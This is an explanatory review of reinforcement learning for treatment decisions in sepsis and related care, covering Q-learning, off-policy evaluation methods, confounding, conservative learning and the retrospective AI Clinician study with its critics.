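# Reinforcement Learning for Treatment Decisions: The Evidence on Patient Outcomes

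## What a learned treatment policy is, and what would count as helping patients

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns which sequence of actions brings the highest total reward over time. In medicine the actions are treatments, and the algorithm learns a policy, which is a rule that maps a patient's current condition to a treatment. Researchers have applied RL to insulin dosing, chemotherapy, mechanical ventilation and phone messages that encourage people to walk more. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found that their number rose sharply after 2020. Most of this research is retrospective, meaning that a team learns a policy from old hospital records and estimates from similar records how well it would have done,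 without treating anyone with it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a good score on historical data is not evidence of better care.

### A patient in septic shock

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Many survivors have lasting physical, cognitive or mental health problems. In septic shock, the circulation also fails and the risk of death is higher.

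Suppose a 58-year-old man who weighs 70 kg has pneumonia, and his mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, has dropped to 52 mm Hg. His doctors have two main ways to support his circulation. Intravenous fluid adds volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine and vasopressin, narrow the blood vessels, which raises the pressure. Norepinephrine also tightens the veins and pushes more blood back to the heart, as *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains, so it has some of the same effect as fluid.

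The first hours of his care are fairly settled. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the panel suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is about two litres for him. If his blood pressure stays low, doctors start a vasopressor, norepinephrine first, and aim initially for 65 mm Hg. If the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, the panel suggests adding vasopressin.

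If a patient's organs still get too little blood after those two litres, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. Two trials of restrictive fluid, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality, according to the review *Sepsis*. Even if the average difference is near zero, some patients may do better with more fluid and others with less. Doctors try to judge which a patient needs every few hours, for days. RL researchers hope that an algorithm trained on thousands of recorded stays could do this better.

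### State, action, reward and value

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show how to turn this kind of care into an RL problem. They took the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis and divided each stay into 4-hour steps. The state is the information the algorithm has at each step, drawn here from 47 recorded features covering demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each has five levels, which are no dose and the four quartiles of the doses doctors gave, so there are 25 combinations. The problem leaves out antibiotics and all other treatments. The reward, the number that scores the result, is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

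A policy, then, returns one of the 25 combinations for every state the man with pneumonia could be in. Its quality is its value, the total reward to expect if doctors followed it from the start:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, T the last step, and 𝔼 the average over patients treated according to π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Counting all the rewards, not only the next one, matters in sepsis because fluid that helps now can collect in the tissues and damage organs later.

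In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, survival earns +100, death earns −100, the discount factor γ is 0.95 and an average stay lasts 13 steps. With 21% of patients dying, the doctors' own policy has a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. If nobody died, the value would be about 51. Discounting also means that a death at step 2 subtracts 90 points while a death at step 13 subtracts only 51, a gap that depends entirely on the choice of γ.

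The reward also has to be chosen, and that choice is harder. A reward for survival is simple, but it arrives only once per patient, so the algorithm needs more data and estimates of a policy's value become noisier (*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, 2021). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) instead rewarded the policy during treatment, whenever a patient's organ-failure score or lactate level fell. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. These rewards give the algorithm feedback every few hours, but the resulting policy may be good at lowering lactate and no better at keeping people alive. Zhao points out that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending people home too early.

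### How Q-learning finds a policy

A common way to find a high-value policy is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pairing of a state with an action. That number estimates the total discounted reward if the patient in state s gets treatment a now and the best treatment at every step afterwards. The table starts with arbitrary values. The algorithm then takes one recorded step at a time, consisting of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects a single entry:

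$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry for the man's present state and a modest norepinephrine dose is 30. Four hours later he is alive, the reward is zero, and the best entry for his new state is 40. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the entry becomes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.95 × 40), or 30.8. Over many passes, the reward for surviving or dying spreads backwards from the last step to the decisions that led there. The finished policy picks the action with the highest entry in each state.

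*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the table converges to the true values. The recorded steps need not be consecutive, so the method can learn from old charts. But the proof requires the data to include every action in every state infinitely many times, and no hospital's records come close to that. Doctors hardly ever leave a patient in deep shock without a vasopressor, so the table's value for withholding one rests on almost no data. The proof also applies only when the values are stored in a table, and Watkins had already shown that the method can fail when they are stored in other ways. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network so that it can take in dozens of raw measurements at once.

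Offline RL learns from a fixed set of records, without giving any new treatment. Online RL keeps learning while it acts on real people, so it can find out about actions that the records lack, but someone has to receive those actions. The risk is small for a phone message, but a wrong vasopressor dose can kill a patient, which is why most RL in medicine is offline.

A policy also differs from a risk model, the more familiar kind of medical machine learning. A risk model might accurately put the man's chance of dying at 40%, but his doctor would not know from that figure whether another litre of fluid would lower it. Risk models can also make good predictions using associations that would be disastrous as advice. If patients on high vasopressor doses die more often, a high dose is a good predictor of death, but cutting the dose would not necessarily save anyone.

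Statisticians worked on treatment rules for years before deep learning. They call a policy of this kind a dynamic treatment regime, meaning a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point, that take in the patient's history and return a treatment. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) credits Murphy and Robins as the pioneers. The statisticians' version of Q-learning works backwards from the last decision. They regress the final outcome on the patient's history and last treatment, then find the treatment with the best predicted outcome for each patient. That prediction becomes the target for a regression one decision earlier. In the tutorial's simulated example, with 500 people and two decisions, the rule for the second decision is "treat if this measurement is below 312". A doctor can read and challenge that rule much more easily than a neural network.

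### Why hospital records mislead

Both traditions face the same problem when the data come from ordinary care. In intensive care, doctors choose treatments mainly by how sick the patient is. Because sicker patients get different treatment, a drug can be associated with the deaths it was meant to prevent. This bias is called confounding by indication.

Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated a treatment that truly cut the odds of death by 40% but was given more often to high-risk patients. A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients made it look useless when high-risk patients were slightly more likely to receive it, and harmful when they were much more likely to. Adjusting for severity corrected this only if the severity score was accurate. With poor scores, larger studies were more likely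 to find statistically significant harm, so a larger dataset does not by itself protect against this bias.

An algorithm can adjust for whatever is in the state, but some of a doctor's reasons are missing from it. SCCM lists mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs that may justify starting a vasopressor at once, alongside the fluid. Doctors find those signs by looking at the patient, so a dataset of vital signs and laboratory results can easily lack them. Two men may then have identical states even though one is visibly closer to death, gets more of the drug, and dies. In the data, they look like the same patient on two doses, so the higher dose appears to have caused the worse outcome.

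Wang and Tom set out two assumptions needed to estimate an optimal regime from such data. The first, positivity, is that every treatment option had some chance of being used for every kind of patient history. The second, no unmeasured confounding, is that among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment was unrelated to prognosis. Researchers can look for violations of positivity by counting how often each treatment was used for similar histories. As Gottesman and colleagues stress, nobody can verify the second assumption from the data. Assessing it takes clinical judgement about what the records leave out.

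In their own attempt, a standard RL algorithm trained on the sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had almost no examples of minimal treatment for these patients, so the algorithm had no bad results to count against it and rated it above treatments with known poor outcomes.

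Randomisation removes the problem because chance, not the doctor's impression, decides who gets which treatment. The sequential multiple assignment randomised trial is designed for studying treatment regimes, and it randomises participants again at each decision stage. The cancer trial in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* is an example.

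### What counts as helping

A policy helps patients if the people treated under it live longer, or live with less disability or pain, than similar people treated without it. This matches the definition of a clinical endpoint as something that reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives, which *Informed decision-making* takes from a working group of the US National Institutes of Health.

Many studies measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood glucose or blood pressure, in place of the result patients care about. Surrogates change sooner and cost less to measure. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* offers a test for telling the two apart, which is whether a patient would accept a treatment with side effects and burdens if this outcome were the only thing to improve. People would accept one for a longer life or easier breathing, but few would for a better physiology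 score.

Blood pressure is a well-established surrogate in cardiovascular disease. Blood glucose has a worse record. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered glucose in a well-conducted trial but was later taken off the European Union's market. A surrogate that is sound in one setting can also be poor in another. In septic shock, the guideline panel recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg over higher ones, so a policy that held the man at 85 would score well on blood pressure but give him no known advantage. In RL, a poor surrogate can do harm both as the reward used to train the policy and as the measure that makes the policy look successful.

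Agreement with doctors is an even weaker sign of benefit. If a policy always made the same choice as the treating doctor, patients would fare as they do now. Any gain has to come from cases where the two differ, and the records contain the least evidence about those cases. High agreement can still reassure a hospital before a trial that a system is unlikely to depart drastically from usual care.

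The treatment a patient receives also depends on the doctor, who may accept, change, delay or ignore the software's recommendation. Even an excellent policy won't help patients if doctors don't follow it. Zhao argues that evaluations should assess the joint policy of doctor and software.

Many researchers score a learned policy from hospital records without using it to treat patients. They have done this most often for sepsis, and in one prominent case for the timing of vasopressin. Others have checked those scores for errors. Some teams test policies on simulated patients, or at the bedside without a randomised comparison. A smaller number run randomised trials of dosing systems and of adaptive support such as therapy contacts, reminders and activity prompts.

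## How a policy that was never used is scored from past records

If a hospital had treated a thousand patients according to a new policy, researchers could find the policy's value by adding up each patient's rewards and averaging the totals. When nobody has used the policy, they try to estimate that average from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way, which is called off-policy evaluation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two families of methods. One reweights the recorded outcomes to resemble those the new policy would have produced. The other fits a model of how patients respond to treatment and uses it to calculate the policy's value.

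### Weighting each patient's record

Reweighting starts from the behaviour policy, the pattern of decisions that the doctors followed. Hospitals don't record how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment, so researchers train a model to predict the doctors' choices from the patient's state. Suppose the model estimates that the man with pneumonia had a 0.5 chance of receiving a modest norepinephrine dose, and the new policy recommends that dose. If he received it, his record counts double at this step, because it also represents a similar patient whose doctor chose something else. If he received anything else, his record gets a weight of zero, because the new policy would not have led to it.

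The weight of a whole record is the product of these ratios over all its steps:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat{\mu}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and μ̂(a|s) is the estimated probability that the doctors gave it. For a policy that always recommends a single action, the top of each fraction is 1 or 0, so one disagreement anywhere in the stay removes the patient. Importance sampling then averages the weighted outcomes of all n patients, where R_i is patient i's total discounted reward:

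$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

If the model of the doctors' choices is right and the assumptions discussed below hold, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many datasets. But the estimate from any one dataset can be an impossible value. Gottesman and colleagues applied unweighted estimators of this kind to sepsis records in which any policy's value must lie between −100 and 100, and the results fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

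Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i R_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) scores a policy with a weighted average of outcomes that real patients had, so the estimate always falls between the best and worst of them. In exchange, the estimate has some bias, which shrinks as the number of records grows. For example, if only one record matches the policy, WIS returns that patient's outcome, whatever the weight. WIS produced the published scores of the AI Clinician, a learned sepsis policy, and of OVISS, a learned rule for starting vasopressin.

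A refinement weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later treatment cannot affect an earlier reward. This helps in diabetes, where a policy might earn a reward every few hours for keeping glucose in range. It helps little in the sepsis problem, where the only reward comes at the end of the stay.

All of these estimates depend on the model of the doctors' choices, and its errors multiply from step to step. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, used a sepsis simulator, where the true behaviour policy was known, and found that weights from an estimated behaviour policy moved further from the correct ones as stays grew longer. The true probabilities are unknown in hospital data, so Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, scored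 the same sepsis policies under four different models of the doctors' choices, ranging from logistic regression to a recurrent neural network.

### How few records are left

Suppose a policy makes 10 decisions per patient, and at each one the doctors chose the recommended action with probability 0.5. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy at all 10 decisions is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about 10 remain in the estimate, each with a weight of 1,024.

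If 10 survivors match, importance sampling puts survival under the policy at 10 × 1,024 / 10,000, an impossible 102%. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but it still relies on about ten people. If 3 of 10 died, the estimated mortality is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Getting 1,000 matching records would take about a million patients. Sepsis stays also tend to be longer than 10 steps. The average in Gottesman and colleagues' data is 13 steps, over which the same 50% agreement at each step leaves 1 matching record in 8,192.

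When the remaining weights are unequal, a simple count of patients is too generous. Researchers use the effective sample size instead:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, it falls to 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

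In real datasets, a policy's score can rest on this few patients. Gottesman and colleagues tested policies on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment left only 167. Matsson learned a drug policy for rheumatoid arthritis, scored it on 779 patients and found an average effective sample size of 3. Giving every treatment at least a 1% chance under the policy raised that to 5. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used 500 held-out patients and reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for a policy that chose at random and 2.1 for an unadapted language model. Under the random policy, one patient carried about 99% of the total weight.

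Even when a policy makes only one or two decisions per patient, few past records will match it if it favours a rarely prescribed drug. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with two decisions each. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the total. Doctors had sent 59% of patients home on one type of combination, while some alternatives went to fewer than 3%.

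The records left after this filter are also unusual. In the sepsis data, the 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. When Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressor, a weighted estimator ranked it above every other policy, including the doctors' own. It ranked first because the only patients who match "never treat" are those whose doctors saw no need for treatment, and few of them died. Weighting can make up for a shortage of untreated severe cases by counting the few that exist many times over, but it can't make up for having none. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same effect for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. The study's authors chose not to use off-policy evaluation.

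Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies close to what doctors already do, or policies that offer several acceptable treatments instead of one. Matsson built policies that choose only among the treatments doctors most often gave in each state. Both approaches leave more records usable for scoring. They also limit how much a policy can improve on current care, since the hospital can score only modest departures from it.

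### Predicting future reward instead

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a small change to a standard algorithm for learning policies. It breaks each record into single steps, as Q-learning does, and then repeats one regression many times. In round k, each step has the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

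and a model such as a neural network learns to predict y from s and a. The fitted model becomes Q_k and supplies the targets for the next round. After the last round, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states.

FQE differs from Q-learning in the second term. In the earlier example, Q-learning used the man's best entry four hours later, which was 40. If the policy under evaluation would give him a different treatment, with an entry of 35, FQE uses 35. It therefore estimates what happens under that fixed policy, including its poor choices, rather than searching for the best treatment.

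FQE can learn from every step of every record, so a patient whose care agreed with the policy only on the second day still provides information about that decision. It also does not require an estimate of the behaviour policy. However, its accuracy depends on the regression model, which must be able to represent the policy's true future rewards, a condition called realisability. Jiang and Li point out that when this condition fails, the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data. Where the policy recommends a treatment that doctors rarely gave, the regression still produces an estimate, but mostly by extrapolating from other treatments.

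Researchers sometimes skip the separate evaluation and report the values that the policy's own training produced. These tend to be too high, because training picks whichever treatment has the highest estimate, and the highest estimate is often too high by chance. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke records, Rhee found that such values were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates.

### Combining the two

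A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. Working backwards from a patient's last step, it computes

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}}(s_t) = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma\,\hat{V}_{\text{DR}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where ρ_t is the ratio π/μ̂ at step t, and Q̂ and V̂ are the model's predictions for the treatment the patient received and for the one the policy would give.

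In a simple example with one decision, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The model predicts 80% survival under the recommended treatment, but the true rate is 70%. Half the patients received that treatment, so their ratio is 2. Their corrected score is on average 0.8 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.8), or 0.6. The other half have a ratio of 0, so their score stays at the model's 0.8. The average over all patients is 0.7, which matches the true rate even though the model's prediction was wrong.

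The estimator is called doubly robust because it approaches the true value as the data grow if either the outcome model or the model of the doctors' choices is right. If the outcome model is good, the corrections are small, so the estimate varies less than an importance sampling estimate. The researchers have to fit the outcome model on different patients from those they use for the corrections.

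*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that the estimator can correct the outcome model's errors only if some patients have nonzero weights. When few do, the errors remain. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, the outcome model alone gave values of 50 and even 70, although 50 already implies that no patient dies. The weighted doubly robust estimate kept some of this overestimation and made the learned policy look better than the doctors. A weighted estimator without an outcome model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy.

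### When nobody recorded how ill the patients were

All the estimators can also fail together, even with plenty of data and correct code. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but it isn't in the records. They give a drug that has no effect to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Mortality is 50% in severe cases and 10% in mild ones, with or without the drug.

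| | Patients given the drug | Deaths | Patients not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Since the drug does nothing, true mortality is 30% under any policy. To score "never treat", importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2, because half of all patients in the records went without the drug. It multiplies the 90 deaths among them by 2 and divides by all 1,000 patients, which gives 18%. WIS also gives 18%. FQE regresses death on treatment and predicts 18% for untreated patients. The doubly robust estimator starts from that prediction, and its correction is zero. "Never treat" therefore appears to prevent 12 deaths per 100 patients, and "always treat" appears to cause 12.

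If the hospital had recorded severity, the weights would be 5 for untreated severe patients and 1.25 for untreated mild ones. The estimate would then be (5 × 50 + 1.25 × 40) / 1,000 = 30%, which is correct. Its effective sample size would be 320, compared with 500 for the biased estimate, so a large effective sample size does not protect against this bias.

Agreement between estimators doesn't rule out bias from unrecorded variables either. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) explain that all the standard estimators become biased when a confounder is missing from the data, because neither the outcome model nor the weights can adjust for it. Disagreement between two estimators shows that at least one is wrong, but they can agree because the estimate is sound or because both depend on the same false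 assumption. In the 2026 language-model study, the doubly robust estimator and FQE used the same fitted predictions, so their agreement was partly built in. Zhao therefore treats agreement as a diagnostic that doesn't settle whether the shared assumptions hold.

The bias can grow quickly when treatment involves many decisions. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin flip fixes each patient's outcome, good or bad, and treatment has no effect. Suppose doctors give the drug at every step with probability 2/3 to patients who will do well and 1/3 to those who won't. Among patients who received it at all 5 steps, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by 32 to 1. After 10 steps the ratio is 1,024 to 1. "Always treat" then appears to give a good outcome in 99.9% of cases, though the true figure is 50%.

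One response is to calculate the range of values for the policy that are consistent with the data, including the worst case, instead of a single number. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this, given a limit on how strongly the hidden variable can influence treatment. Namkoong and colleagues express that limit as Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden variable can change the odds of a treatment. In the coin-flip example, the odds go from 1:2 to 2:1, so Γ is 4. Analysts can raise Γ until the policy's apparent advantage disappears, and then ask doctors whether hidden influence that strong is plausible.

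This works best when hidden information affects only one decision. In a simulated sepsis dataset, with hidden influence set to Γ = 5 for the first antibiotic decision and none afterwards, the method of Namkoong and colleagues could still show that giving antibiotics was better for Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound failed at 1.75. Bruns-Smith (2022) notes in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that their bounds are informative only in this one-decision case. Vasopressor dosing fits this case poorly, because a doctor who looks at a patient's skin on the first morning will look again that afternoon, so hidden information can affect later doses too.

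### Which assumptions the records can test

The estimators assume positivity, at least for every treatment the policy recommends, and no unmeasured confounding, the two assumptions that Wang and Tom set out. Because they use a state instead of the full history, they also assume that the state captures everything in that history that matters for what happens next.

The data cannot rule out unmeasured confounding, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes it as often present in practice. An emergency doctor told Namkoong and colleagues that unrecorded factors often influence the first antibiotic decision. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis.

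Counting past treatments in each patient state shows which ones the records lack, but not what those treatments would have done. The counts also depend on how researchers define the states. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a model of sepsis care built from hospital records for comparing policies. The model has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, and it estimates a treatment's effect in a state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. Of the 17,825 combinations, 2,238 meet that threshold. For the rest, the model uses the average effect of the well-recorded treatments in the same state. Under an optional setting, the patient dies instead.

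If rare treatments are assumed to have average outcomes, a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival, about the same as the doctors. If rare treatments are assumed to kill, it achieves 1%, and the doctors' figure falls to 42% because they sometimes give rare treatments too. A policy's true survival rate is above the second figure, but it is below the first only if rare treatments are no better than common ones, which the records can't show. Without that assumption, the data showed which policy was better in only 6.6% of the comparisons where at least one policy used rare treatments. The best policy limited to well-recorded treatments reached 87.5% survival, but the doctors' true figure in this model could be as high as 89.2%.

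Researchers can also use the data to detect a bad state definition. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, treated each group as a state and learned a sepsis policy. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, with the same patients and algorithm, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, they agreed on 14%. Researchers can also test whether earlier measurements improve predictions of the next state. If they do, the current state leaves something out. These tests can't detect omitted factors that the hospital never measured.

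### What pessimistic learning can repair

Sparse data can distort learning as well as evaluation. If a neural network overestimates the value of a treatment that rarely appears in the records, Q-learning selects that estimate and uses it to calculate the values of earlier decisions, which spreads the error. Because the set of records is fixed, no new data can reveal the mistake.

Pessimistic methods mark down treatments with little data behind them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. In the most common version, training minimises

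$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\mu}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The second part is ordinary Q-learning, which pulls each entry towards its target y. The first part is the penalty. Its logarithm is close to the highest value in the state, and the term after it is the average value of the treatments doctors gave. If nearly every patient in a state got a treatment the network values at 30, and the network values an untried one at 60, the penalty is about 30 times λ. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the 60 and raising the 30. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to what the doctors did.

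Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough λ, the estimated value of a policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The required λ shrinks as the data grow. On some benchmark control tasks, the method earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods. In medicine, the method addresses the failure in which a sepsis algorithm favoured minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

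But the proof does not account for confounders missing from the records. In the example of the useless drug, 500 patients received it and 500 did not, so neither option is rare. The records show 82% survival without the drug and 58% with it. The penalty can narrow that gap but not reverse it, because it stops favouring either option once their values are equal. The learned policy therefore still withholds the drug and is predicted to save lives by doing so. Zhao notes more generally that conservative methods limit extrapolation beyond the data but cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses a causal adjustment for hidden confounders and, separately, pessimism for thin data.

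Rhee's stroke study shows how a conservatively trained policy can still look better than it is. The reward came mainly from a 7-point disability score three months after the stroke, with a penalty for early deterioration. Scored by FQE, a policy trained with conservative Q-learning beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), equivalent to about 0.06 points on the disability scale. A standard sensitivity analysis suggested that only a very strong unrecorded confounder could account for the advantage. But when Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by each patient's condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.291).

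Subtracting a prediction made before treatment should not change the true gap between two policies, since both start with the same patients. The drop suggests that FQE had counted differences in how ill patients were on arrival as benefits of the policy, even though the registry had recorded their severity. The comparison is imperfect because the adjusted reward also left out a separate penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. Rhee also estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the whole drop.

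## Retrospective studies of sepsis care: the AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in 2018 by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London and MIT, introduced the AI Clinician, a learned policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The paper reported that the policy's estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' treatment, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the policy's recommendations. Both results came from old records, and no patient had been treated under the policy.

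### From hospital records to a policy

The team learned the policy from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They reserved a larger database for the final test, the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which belongs to the medical-device company Philips and covers 459 intensive care units across the United States. The team dropped 331 of those units because their drug and fluid records were too patchy, leaving 128 units with 79,073 eligible admissions.

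For each Boston patient, they took the records from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after and cut them into 4-hour steps, giving at most 18 decisions per stay. Each step had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and past illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. The treatments were the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses that Gottesman and colleagues used. For the 70 kg man with pneumonia, the middle vasopressor level is about 6 to 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, and the top fluid level is more than 530 mL in four hours.

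The researchers then counted how often patients in each state moved to each of the other states after each treatment. These counts gave them a simple model of sepsis, in which a patient in state 517 who gets treatment 8 has a certain chance of being in any other state four hours later. The reward was +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

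They used policy iteration to find the best policy in this model. The algorithm starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until nothing changes. Unlike Q-learning, which learns from one recorded step at a time, it uses the table of counts.

The training data were sparse, with 13,666 patients and about 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 steps, to cover 18,750 pairings of a state with a treatment. That averages about ten steps per pairing, but doctors had not spread their choices evenly, so some pairings had fewer. The team therefore removed any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only treatments that doctors had used with some regularity.

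### Choosing one policy from 500

The result depends on which patients fall into the training set and how the clustering algorithm groups them, so the team repeated the procedure 500 times. They scored each candidate with WIS on the 20% of Boston patients left out of its training, and kept the one whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower bound. Picking the best of 500 scores favours candidates that scored well by chance. The eRI test guards against this because the team did not use the eRI patients to choose a candidate.

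A single disagreement between the doctors and the policy would remove a patient from the estimate, so the team scored a softened version of the policy, which gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and shares the other 1% among the remaining treatments. This gives every patient some weight but has little effect in practice. If the 1% is split evenly over 24 treatments, one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have, before any adjustment for how common the doctors' choices were. The estimate still comes mainly from patients whose care matched the policy almost completely.

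For the eRI patients, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' care and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 84.5 implies that no more than about 8% of patients die. In the actual eRI records, 16.4% died in hospital. The policy would have to halve mortality only by changing the doses of two familiar treatments. In the same paper, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed. An error in the evaluation is a much more likely explanation for a gain that large.

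The score was also sensitive to the estimate of what doctors would have done. When the team held the policy fixed and replaced the model of the doctors' behaviour with 500 alternatives, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases.

The second result came from a concordance analysis, which compares patients whose recorded care agreed with the policy against those whose care did not. Doctors gave very close to the recommended dose of vasopressor 58% of the time and of fluid 36% of the time. When their vasopressor dose differed, it was lower than the recommendation in 75% of cases. Patients in the eRI records received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have received one 30% of the time under the policy. When the researchers averaged the gap between actual and recommended dose over each patient's stay, mortality was lowest where the gap was smallest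 and rose as doses went further above or below the recommendation.

### The claim that the system beat doctors 98% of the time

Imperial College London's communications staff promoted the study in an article, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. In it, Wighton wrote that the system's decision matched or was better than the human doctors' 98% of the time. Wighton also wrote that the team hoped to trial the system in UK intensive care units and was seeking to commercialise it.

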